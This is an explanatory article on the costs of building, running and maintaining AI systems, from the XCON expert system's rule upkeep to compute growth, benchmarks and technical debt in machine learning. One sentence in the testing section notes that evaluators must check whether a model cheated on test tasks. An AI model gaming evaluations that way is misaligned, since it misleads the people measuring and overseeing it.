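# The costs of building, maintaining and running AI systems, and whether they limit progress

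## The costs of an AI system and what it means for a cost to limit progress

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system pays for computer chips, staff and data to build it, for more chips and electricity whenever somebody uses it, and for the work of keeping it correct as the world changes. Since the 1980s, when many AI programs consisted of rules that people wrote by hand, critics and practitioners have predicted that one or another of these costs would limit progress. They first pointed to the labour of revising rules, then to the care of data, then to the computation that goes into a single model, and more recently to chips, electric power, daily operation and finance.

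Much of the argument concerns compute, the computing power used for AI, which people measure in arithmetic operations, chips or money. It also concerns a few frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Their costs have grown enormously, but whether this has slowed growth in AI capabilities is a separate question.

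### From first experiment to retirement

Before the final training run, the one large computation that produces a released frontier model, researchers train small models to find out which ideas work, generate artificial training text, and carry out trial runs at larger scale. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, notes that these trial runs are often called "derisking runs". Researchers also train some models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on all this work with spending on final runs. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The error bars are wide. Chips also stand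 idle more often during experiments, while engineers debug or restart failed jobs, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Headlines usually quote the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI calculates this by spreading the cost of the chip cluster over the training period. It estimates about $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), in 2023 dollars. Neither figure includes staff, which Epoch AI found made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Developers also buy data, by licensing text or paying specialists to write and grade examples.

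The next step is testing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, one evaluation takes about 1,000 separate runs. In theory it should finish in a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

After release, the developer pays for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests or do tasks. It also pays for upkeep, the recurring work of keeping the system correct and usable as its data, code, hardware and users change. When the developer retires the model, customers who built software around it have to move to a successor and test their software again.

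| Cost | When somebody pays it | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Before release, and again for the next model | Number and scale of the ideas tried |
| Final training run | Once per released model | Number of chips, length of the run |
| Staff | Continuously | Headcount and pay |
| Data | Mostly before release | Volume, and the expertise it calls for |
| Testing | Before release and after each large change | Number and length of the test tasks |
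| Inference | With every use | Number and length of the requests |
| Upkeep | As long as the system is in service | Changes in data, code, hardware and users |

The distinction between one-off and running costs matters because only the one-off cost per request falls as use grows. If a model costs F to develop and v to run per request, then n requests cost F/n + v each. A final training run of $500 million adds 50 cents to each of a billion requests, but half a cent to each of 100 billion, while v stays the same. The distinction is blurred in practice, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays the "one-off" cost again for every new model. Data centres and their chips also have to be financed in advance. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Inference is therefore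 a running cost to a developer that rents its chips, but the rent mostly repays money the data centre's owner has already spent.

### When a cost limits progress

Discussions of these sums often conflate three claims: that AI is expensive, that its cost is rising, and that its cost slows the growth of capability. The figures above show that AI is expensive, and there is equally good evidence that its cost is rising. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

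The price of a given level of AI ability is falling, even as the newest abilities become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models.

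The cost of an input slows progress if progress would have been faster had the input been cheaper or more plentiful. Rising spending is poor evidence of this, because companies also spend more when spending produces results.

An input is a binding limit if a shortage of it is slowing progress now. This doesn't depend on price alone, since a developer may be able to buy all it can use of an expensive input but find no more of a cheap one for sale. Three signs suggest that an input is binding, though each can mislead: progress slows when the input grows more slowly, buyers with money cannot get it, and developers drop research that they would otherwise do.

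The computing power that the industry added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the supply of new chips had been the binding limit, gains in capability would probably have slowed too. Instead, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch's own index (explained below) since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. This is evidence against a binding shortage of chips over these two years, but it is not decisive. Reasoning models arrived as growth in chip supply slowed, and more chips might have brought still faster gains. Frontier developers could also expand their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger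 share of the total, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI argues that once they can no longer increase their share, the whole build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Unmet demand is easier to observe. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But a shortage usually raises prices before supplies run out, and a buyer who gets chips by outbidding someone else has a cost problem. A shortage of inference could also slow research, depending on whether developers take chips away from their researchers to serve customers.

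Abandoned research is the hardest sign to detect, since experiments that nobody ran leave little trace. One small documented case comes from research on measuring AI. In a piece by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind METR's best-known study admits that the team did the least work that would give a robust result, because writing tasks and paying people to attempt them was so expensive. The researcher adds that the data are therefore too thin for some further analyses. Scarcity can also redirect research, and a dropped project is a loss to the field only if nothing as good takes its place. Epoch AI observes that developers with little compute are pushed towards risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while richer rivals may keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them so much more.

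A binding limit can slow progress without stopping it, whereas a ceiling would stop capability from rising however long developers kept working. The length of training runs is an example of a limit that could slow progress. Since 2020, frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that waits can start later with better chips and methods. If the trend continues, developers will reach that point around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing took the place of longer runs, growth in training compute would drop from 5x a year to about 3.6x (5 divided by 1.4), which is still very fast. Even that slowdown is not certain, since developers could add chips faster.

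A cost can also pass to somebody else. When a developer rents a data centre from the cloud company that built it, the developer spends less at the start, but the building still costs the same. Latecomers can avoid part of the cost of exploration by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on them. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits the idea that it could skip experiments others had paid for. Z.ai's share does not fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right. Such a transfer affects progress only if it changes how much research somebody is able or willing to pay for.

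### The growth identity

For compute, the relation between money and progress has a simple arithmetic core. A developer that spends S dollars on training at P operations per dollar obtains S × P operations. P is the price-performance of the hardware. Better methods obtain more capability from the same number of operations, and A stands for this algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is then S × P × A, so that a run which needs half the operations last year's methods needed counts double. Since the quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply as well:

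growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The two models priced above illustrate the spending and hardware terms. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and cost $40 million, while training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost $500 million. Compute rose 24-fold and spending rose 12.5-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.9 times as much compute for Grok 4 as for GPT-4.

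In Epoch AI's figures of November 2026 for the field as a whole, training cost grows about 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49x. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2x a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5x for frontier language models (90% interval 4x to 6x). On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the 5.2x and better hardware for the rest. Epoch AI likewise found that most of the growth in compute since 2010 came from higher spending. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, by perhaps 3x a year on one uncertain estimate, which would bring growth in effective compute to around 16x a year.

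The identity holds by definition, but nobody knows its terms to within a few per cent, so 5.2 and 5 agree more closely than the data would lead us to expect. The compute trend starts in 2020, whereas the hardware trend covers only 2023 to 2025 and has an uncertainty interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. Epoch AI bases the hardware trend on each chip's purchase price, excluding the server, and the peak speed on its specification sheet. It also averages over all the AI chips it tracks, most of which were never used in a frontier run. The choice of cost series matters even more. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, which would make the product only 3.6x.

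The identity has no separate term for the length of a training run. If "spending" means the cost of the chips for the duration of the run, as in Epoch AI's estimates, a longer run appears as more spending. If it means the purchase price of the cluster, a developer that trains for six months instead of three doubles its compute without spending more on chips, and the identity misses the gain. Splitting compute growth into physical quantities measures run length separately. Epoch AI did this for a somewhat different selection of models and found yearly growth of 1.69x in the number of chips, 1.53x in training time and 1.41x in the speed of each chip. The identity also omits utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, which improved by perhaps 1.1x a year in a small sample.

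The larger omissions from this calculation of training cost are whole categories of spending, namely experiments and inference. If a developer gets better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, the calculated cost stays the same, though the developer may spend much more.

### Two measures of capability

Effective compute is an input, so judging whether a cost slowed progress also requires a measure of the resulting capabilities. A single benchmark is a poor measure because, as Epoch AI points out, models come close to the maximum score within one to three years. After that, the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones.

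Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score, and it estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. An old and a new model can be compared even if they share no test, because a chain of other models and tests connects them. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. In principle, ten points represent the same step anywhere on the scale, so a bend in the trend would indicate faster or slower progress. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and the ECI then overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

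METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. METR has professionals attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs a model several times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 50% time horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

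Time horizon estimates are imprecise at the top of the range, where METR had few tasks that the best models failed. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More tasks will narrow the interval, but they do not make equal proportional increases in the time horizon equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to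 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models whose time horizon rose quickly through the easy range and then more slowly might therefore have been improving at the same pace throughout.

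## Hand-written AI programs and the cost of keeping them up to date, 1980 to 2011

The best-known commercial AI programs of the 1980s were expert systems, which applied the knowledge of human specialists to a narrow task. Programmers interviewed the specialists and wrote what they learned as IF-THEN rules. Whenever the facts changed, somebody had to find the affected rules and rewrite them. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ran one of the largest expert systems, XCON. Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, judged in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that keeping the rules up to date was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

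### How XCON worked and grew

DEC let customers choose a computer's parts from a long list, so most orders were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where everything should go. DEC tried three times to automate this job with conventional programs. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), those attempts failed at least partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of the program interacted, or to add to them. DEC then turned to John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, went into regular use in January 1980.

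McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how the program worked. A database held descriptions of the available components, and a "working memory" held the facts about the current order and the layout so far. On each cycle, the program compared the conditions of every rule with the working memory, chose one rule whose conditions held, and carried out its actions. These changed the working memory, so different rules applied on the next cycle. If several rules applied at once, the program favored one that matched a larger set of facts, on the assumption that its author had written it for a special case. One rule, for example, applied when the program was looking for a place for a terminal interface and a suitable circuit board had enough free slots. The program then checked whether the cabinet had panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

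The first version had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write, and could handle simple orders. McDermott then showed its output to DEC's specialists, who explained what was wrong, and each correction usually led to several related rules. Five months later there were 750 rules, so special cases had taken twice as many as the basic task. In a trial on 50 orders, six specialists found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports concerned incorrect rules and another fifth missing ones, so rule problems affected about 16% of all orders. Another fifth were false alarms. The trial had not exposed the rule problems because its orders covered very few of the combinations that customers could ask for.

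*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year.

| Date | Rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
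| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The later figures come from different authors, who may have counted differently or some time before publication, so the jump between 1986 and 1987 may be exaggerated. Bobrow and colleagues also report that about half of the added rules refined knowledge the program already had. Another 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% with new tasks such as planning the layout of cabinets on a customer's floor.

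XCON seems to have repaid this work many times over. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports estimated savings of $25 million a year and says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Bobrow and colleagues put the development effort at more than 50 person-years and called the upkeep expensive but well worth the money. Even at $200,000 per person-year, a deliberately high assumption for the time, 50 person-years would have cost $10 million, less than half of one year's estimated savings.

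### Why changes became harder

McDermott had found the early version of XCON easy to extend. In 1980 his team added the ability to handle special customer requests, which nobody had planned for, with almost no change to the existing rules. In 1987 Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

Part of the trouble was that specialists could say what the program was missing only when they saw it make a mistake. Programmers therefore had to add knowledge piece by piece, and the program became repetitive and convoluted. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting all of it, reducing it from 750 rules to 500 while giving it new abilities. McDermott expected it to need at least one more rewrite.

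The rules also affected one another in ways their text did not show. A new rule can apply in any cycle when its conditions hold, including cycles its author never considered, and may then displace an older rule. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a technical report from the University of Maryland, lists the usual complaints about large rule-based programs: rules apply when they shouldn't, or in the wrong order, and programmers struggle to modify the program's behaviour. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, add that programmers usually fail to specify what a rule is for. One condition may describe the hardware while the next serves only to delay the rule until others have run, and someone revising the rule years later may be unable to tell which is which.

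DEC also had trouble finding people to do the work. In 1980 it set up a group of 12, five of whom looked after the rules. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after DEC's second expert system, XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components, so DEC had to train others. It later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit also recalls several groups at DEC competing for the few highly trained AI researchers available. In the early 1980s, then, DEC seems to have been limited by a shortage of skilled people rather than of money or projects.

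Computing time was easier to deal with. The average order's processor time rose from about 2.5 minutes at the end of 1979 to 15 minutes by August 1980, mainly because DEC moved the program to a different computer. McDermott expected a faster version of the underlying software to cut this to about 1.5 minutes without changes to the rules.

To make upkeep easier, DEC developed a new rule-based language called RIME and began using it to write XCON's successor, XCON-in-RIME. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC's own specialists, cites a paper in which Bachant described RIME as preliminary work towards a knowledge-acquisition tool. Such tools help people enter and check knowledge. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, by Birmingham and Klinker, reviews a class of them that start from a fixed method of solving the problem and a fixed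 structure for the knowledge. Because the structure specifies where each piece of knowledge belongs, these tools can check it for errors and generate some of the code. Soloway and colleagues assessed XCON-in-RIME while DEC was still writing it, so they could judge its potential for easier upkeep but had no evidence from years of routine use.

### The limit that upkeep implies

Suppose that a team can make T rule changes a year, counting each new rule as one change, and that a fraction f of the program's R rules needs changing every year. Upkeep then takes fR changes, which leaves T − fR for new rules. Growth stops when nothing is left, at

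R = T/f.

With 6,200 rules and f at one half, XCON needed about 3,100 changes a year to stay up to date, or 12 per working day. It had also grown by nearly 900 rules a year on average, so the team must have been making around 4,000 changes a year, more than three quarters of them for upkeep. If the team could not have made more changes than that, XCON would have stopped growing at 4,000/0.5 = 8,000 rules.

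A program maintained by a team with constant output should grow quickly at first and then level off. When f is one half, the gap between the program's size and its limit shrinks by about 39% a year. XCON's rule count instead grew faster after 1984 than before. Either a smaller share of the rules needed changing in the early years, or DEC kept increasing the number of changes it could make, which the program's savings would easily have paid for. The formula therefore gives the largest program that a given team can maintain, but a company that profits from the program can hire a larger team.

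The outlook was worse for AI as a whole, because all 6,200 rules concerned one manufacturer's computers. A program with similar expertise in 100 subjects would need 620,000 rules and 310,000 changes a year, even if rules for one subject never interfered with those for another. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, only a few expert systems ever reached thousands of rules. Maintenance may have limited the size of the others, though many tasks probably didn't need that many rules.

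Neither f nor T is a firm number. The 50% reported for XCON doesn't separate changes the program needed to stay correct from improvements DEC could have done without. If only half the changes were unavoidable, f would be 0.25 and the limit 16,000 rules. But T falls as changes become harder, which RIME was supposed to prevent. If the same team had managed only 3,100 changes a year instead of 4,000, the limit would have been 6,200 rules, the size XCON had reached.

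Besides hiring more people or giving them better tools, a company could lower f by choosing a task that changes slowly. This helps only up to a point because, as Schoen, Smith and Buchanan (1988) observed, new knowledge in the field and the wish to use a system for more purposes drive changes throughout its life. Rewriting a program can also provide the same ability with fewer rules, as McDermott's rewrite did in 1980. The limit disappears if people no longer have to write the rules, for example because the program learns from data. McDermott saw this in 1981, when he blamed the convoluted state of such programs partly on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn".

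### Lanier's argument about software in general

In 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier extended the complaint from expert systems to all software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge, he argued that software was getting slower and more bloated as hardware improved. His old laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, and a far more powerful one ten years later took all night. Lanier was disputing a prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others that steadily improving hardware would soon produce machines as capable as people, perhaps by 2020. The prediction relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

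Lanier gave several reasons for this. In many programs, the work grows faster than the amount of data. If it grows with the square of the data, for instance, a tenfold increase in both data and processor speed makes the program take ten times as long (10²/10). Different parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The laptop's disk capacity, for example, had grown faster than the speed of its disk connections. Lanier's main concern was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small mismatch can stop a program instead of making it slightly worse. As a program grows, it accumulates old code, and programmers have to do more work to reconcile parts written for different purposes. Planning ahead would make later changes easier, but it takes time, so programmers under pressure take shortcuts that make the problem worse.

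Lanier leaned towards the view that all this was part of the nature of software rather than human error, though he admitted that his support for it was only metaphorical. He thought that in both evolution and computing, whatever can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug but would take ages to evolve into owls. He applied this to the idea that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, might grow large enough to rewrite the operating system it ran on. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

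Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, also on Edge, that Lanier was offering anecdotes and engineering frustrations more than arguments. He called this "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's term for how people struggling with today's difficulties underestimate where a trend is heading. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anybody could finish the rest in 15 years. If their yearly output had doubled each year, they would have needed between 13 and 14 years. Kurzweil also pointed to the Internet, which had tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s. Because that number was doubling every year, it could be expected to reach tens of millions a decade later.

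Both of Kurzweil's examples show that people can badly underestimate exponential growth if they judge it by its early years, but they are weak evidence against Lanier. A genome doesn't have to be transcribed again, whereas half of XCON's rules needed attention again within a year. If finished work keeps creating more work, doubling the effort doesn't necessarily double what a program can do.

### The complexity brake

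The best-known objection to Kurzweil in 2011 was about scientific understanding. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045 in an essay in *MIT Technology Review*. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* defines this as the point at which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: work out in detail how the brain functions, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Even a good scan would not be enough to copy a brain, they argued, because scientists would still need to know how its parts behave.

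Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow brain science. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the structure of the brain is "getting harder as we learn more", since each discovery reveals further variation to explain. If every step takes twice as much effort as the last, research effort that doubles every year still produces only one step a year. AI Impacts notes that Allen and Greaves also applied the brake to AI research.

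XCON's maintainers knew how to configure a computer but struggled to keep thousands of written rules in line with that knowledge. A better programming language would have helped DEC with this upkeep. Allen and Greaves made a different argument, about knowledge of how the brain works that nobody had yet and that a better language would not have provided.

A week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, and that he had ignored its arguments and cited only a 2001 essay. In that essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil argued that capable methods help people create still more capable ones, so technology advances at least exponentially, and forecasters who overlook this underestimate long-run progress. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether this feedback was stronger than the brake. AI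 Impacts found that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle the dispute, and called for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Slow progress towards a distant goal is not enough to show whether researchers will reach it by a given year.

Cannon (2011) disputed the premise instead, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scanning.

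### Which premise failed

Cannon was right about the premise, though the systems that proved him right were built by training on data, not by scanning brains. Since 2012, AI developers have increasingly relied on such systems, whose rules nobody wrote or fully understands. AI capabilities have grown as the previous section described, even though neuroscientists still have no detailed account of human thought. A comment in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* records one of Allen's examples of what AI could not do, which was to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Language models now routinely make such inferences, although no programmer has given them a rule about tightrope walkers. The forecast that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045 is still open.

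Lanier's position is harder to judge. He allowed for unforeseen intellectual achievements, and methods for training large models on data may well be one. He was wrong to suppose that a program that runs on slow-changing software could not change very much, since neural networks became far more capable without anyone first rewriting the operating systems they ran on. But his description of ordinary software has proved more accurate. Much as DEC wrote XCON, people wrote the operating systems, databases and business programs that AI depends on, and R = T/f applies to them if R stands for lines of code instead of rules. AI systems that maintain code could raise T considerably, but Lanier suspected that the shortcuts behind brittle software might appear "even if non-human agents were writing the code".

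## Learned models and the upkeep of their data and surrounding software, since 2012

Developers train a learned model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the examples. In older kinds of machine learning, people had to work out by hand which properties of the data the model should use. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and spread quickly after 2012, automated much of that work. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes deep learning as a new way of programming, in which developers train a program on data instead of specifying it in code.

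Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, studied seven projects, one of them at a gaming company that relied on hand-written rules to catch stolen credit cards. A small team there trained a model on payment details, customer histories and the way people played. When thieves change their methods, a company can retrain such a model on recent cases, whereas with rules somebody has to spot and describe the new pattern. But somebody still has to label the recent cases, keep the data arriving in the expected form, and connect the model to the payment system, a job that fell to a different department at this company.

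Learning from data therefore eased the limit that upkeep had placed on programs like XCON. The upkeep of a learned model depends more on how many data sources it uses and how many other programs use its output than on how many patterns it has learned. It can learn thousands more patterns from the same sources without adding to the staff's work.

### Hidden technical debt

The best-known account of the work that remained is a Google paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). It reported that teams could build and launch learned systems quickly and cheaply but found them difficult and expensive to maintain. Technical debt, a term the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, means future upkeep that developers create by taking shortcuts. Programmers could find much of the debt in ordinary software by inspecting the code, but in learned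 systems a good deal of it lay in the data and in the connections between systems.

One cause was entanglement. A model weighs its inputs together, so a change to one can alter the influence of all the others, which Sculley and colleagues summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their hypothetical cases, a company switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model's data, and the model keeps relying on them for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which seems harmless, and the model breaks. Fixing a data source that has always been slightly wrong can also make predictions worse, because the model will have learned to compensate for the error.

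Correction cascades begin when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output. Suppose a bank's model of city house prices overvalues suburban houses by $20,000, and a second model learns to subtract $20,000. If the bank later fixes the city model, its suburban estimates will be $20,000 too low until it retrains the second model. Once several corrections depend on one another, improving any of them can make the whole system worse.

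The team that owns a model may also not know who uses it. Suppose a fraud team writes its scores to a shared log, and the marketing department, without telling the fraud team, starts to refuse discounts to customers who score above 0.5. If the fraud team then rescales its scores so that the same customers score 0.3, it won't know to warn marketing, which will start giving discounts to suspected fraudsters. Sculley and colleagues called such users "undeclared consumers" and recommended access controls.

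A model in service can influence the data it later learns from, creating a feedback loop. Two models can also influence each other. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, a change to the first alters what visitors click on, and the second learns from those clicks. No code links the models, so an engineer would not find the connection by inspecting either program.

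Glue code, the last of these problems, carries data into and out of a general-purpose software package. Sculley and colleagues thought that a mature system might consist of at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue. This was a rough estimate from experience, though other writers have often repeated it. Arpteg and colleagues described a neural network that several Swedish banks had used for more than ten years to value property. It began with data from an existing database and many old scripts running on assorted systems. Glue code can slow improvement directly because it ties a system to the peculiarities of one package, which may make it too expensive even to test a better one.

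Sculley and colleagues cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly. But they gave no estimate of routine upkeep costs, and they acknowledged that technical debt has no strict measure. They were also writing about specialised models, and a mature system might run dozens or hundreds of these at once.

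Later surveys have mostly added to the list of types of technical debt. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and distinguished 31 types, including feedback loops and undeclared consumers. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used 42 studies to define one more, algorithm debt, which developers create when they knowingly choose an inefficient algorithm to save time. Neither count measures how much the debt costs.

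Practitioners agree that data is a large part of the problem, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) asked nine practitioners from three Brazilian organisations about 34 possible causes of debt. The practitioners rated 24 of them highly relevant, and 14 of those 24 concerned the preparation of data before training. But 17 of the original 34 also concerned data preparation, so its share rose only from 50% to 58%. The researchers left deployment and monitoring off the list because, they said, these phases don't usually produce machine-learning code.

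### One model for many businesses

Large language models made it possible for one general-purpose model to do the work of many specialised ones. Suppose that n businesses each spend m a year on the upkeep of their own models. If they rent one model instead, its provider spends M a year on upkeep and each business spends a on adapting to it. Renting takes less work overall if

M/n + a < m.

With enough customers, M/n becomes negligible and only a and m matter to the comparison. The businesses no longer have to label examples or retrain anything, but they do have to check their software whenever the provider changes the model. If the provider changed the model twice a year, a business with 20 applications that each take 30 hours to retest and adjust would spend 1,200 hours a year on this work, about two thirds of a full-time job.

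Much of this work concerns prompts, the written instructions that a business sends to the model with each request. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, point out that even well-made prompts need continual adjustment as providers update their models. Businesses may also have to revise their tests and the code that passes the model's answers to other programs. In Sculley and colleagues' terms, a rented model is an unstable input, because somebody else can change it. Their remedy was to keep a frozen copy until the team had checked the new version. A customer can do this only until the provider retires the old version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers to test their applications on newer models well before the retirement date.

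Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public "scales roughly linearly" with their number. Part of the cost arises because each model needs some chips standing ready with its parameters loaded, however few people use it. If that minimum is b chips, K models tie up at least K × b. Retiring a little-used model releases its b chips and means staff no longer have to keep its software working. It saves less of the computation used for customers' requests, because most customers will presumably send those requests to another model.

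In the forum discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, outsiders questioned how large this burden is. One asked how Anthropic's explanation fits with OpenAI offering about 100 models to developers. Another thought most of the cost came from answering millions of users, so running an old model occasionally would take very little computing power.

Storing a model costs far less than serving it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of every model it publicly releases for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a small, low-cost step. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users because many of them, and many researchers, found it particularly compelling. A provider can therefore keep an old model running if it thinks the expense is worthwhile. Retiring models also hinders research, because scientists lose access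 to models they were comparing over time.

### Counting the debt in software

Recent measurements of technical debt mostly rely on source code comments, such as "TODO" or "HACK", in which programmers acknowledge an unfinished or makeshift solution. Searching for these comments takes little effort, even across many projects, but it misses any debt that nobody wrote down, and the problem behind a comment may take ten minutes or several months to fix.

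In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) compared three groups of 159 projects each: projects that use or support large language models, older machine-learning projects, and projects without machine learning. They used an automatic detector to find code comments admitting technical debt, and traced when programmers added and removed them.

| | Language-model projects | Older machine-learning projects | Other software |
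|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments admitting debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before a project's first admission | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days an admission remained | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share of admissions later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

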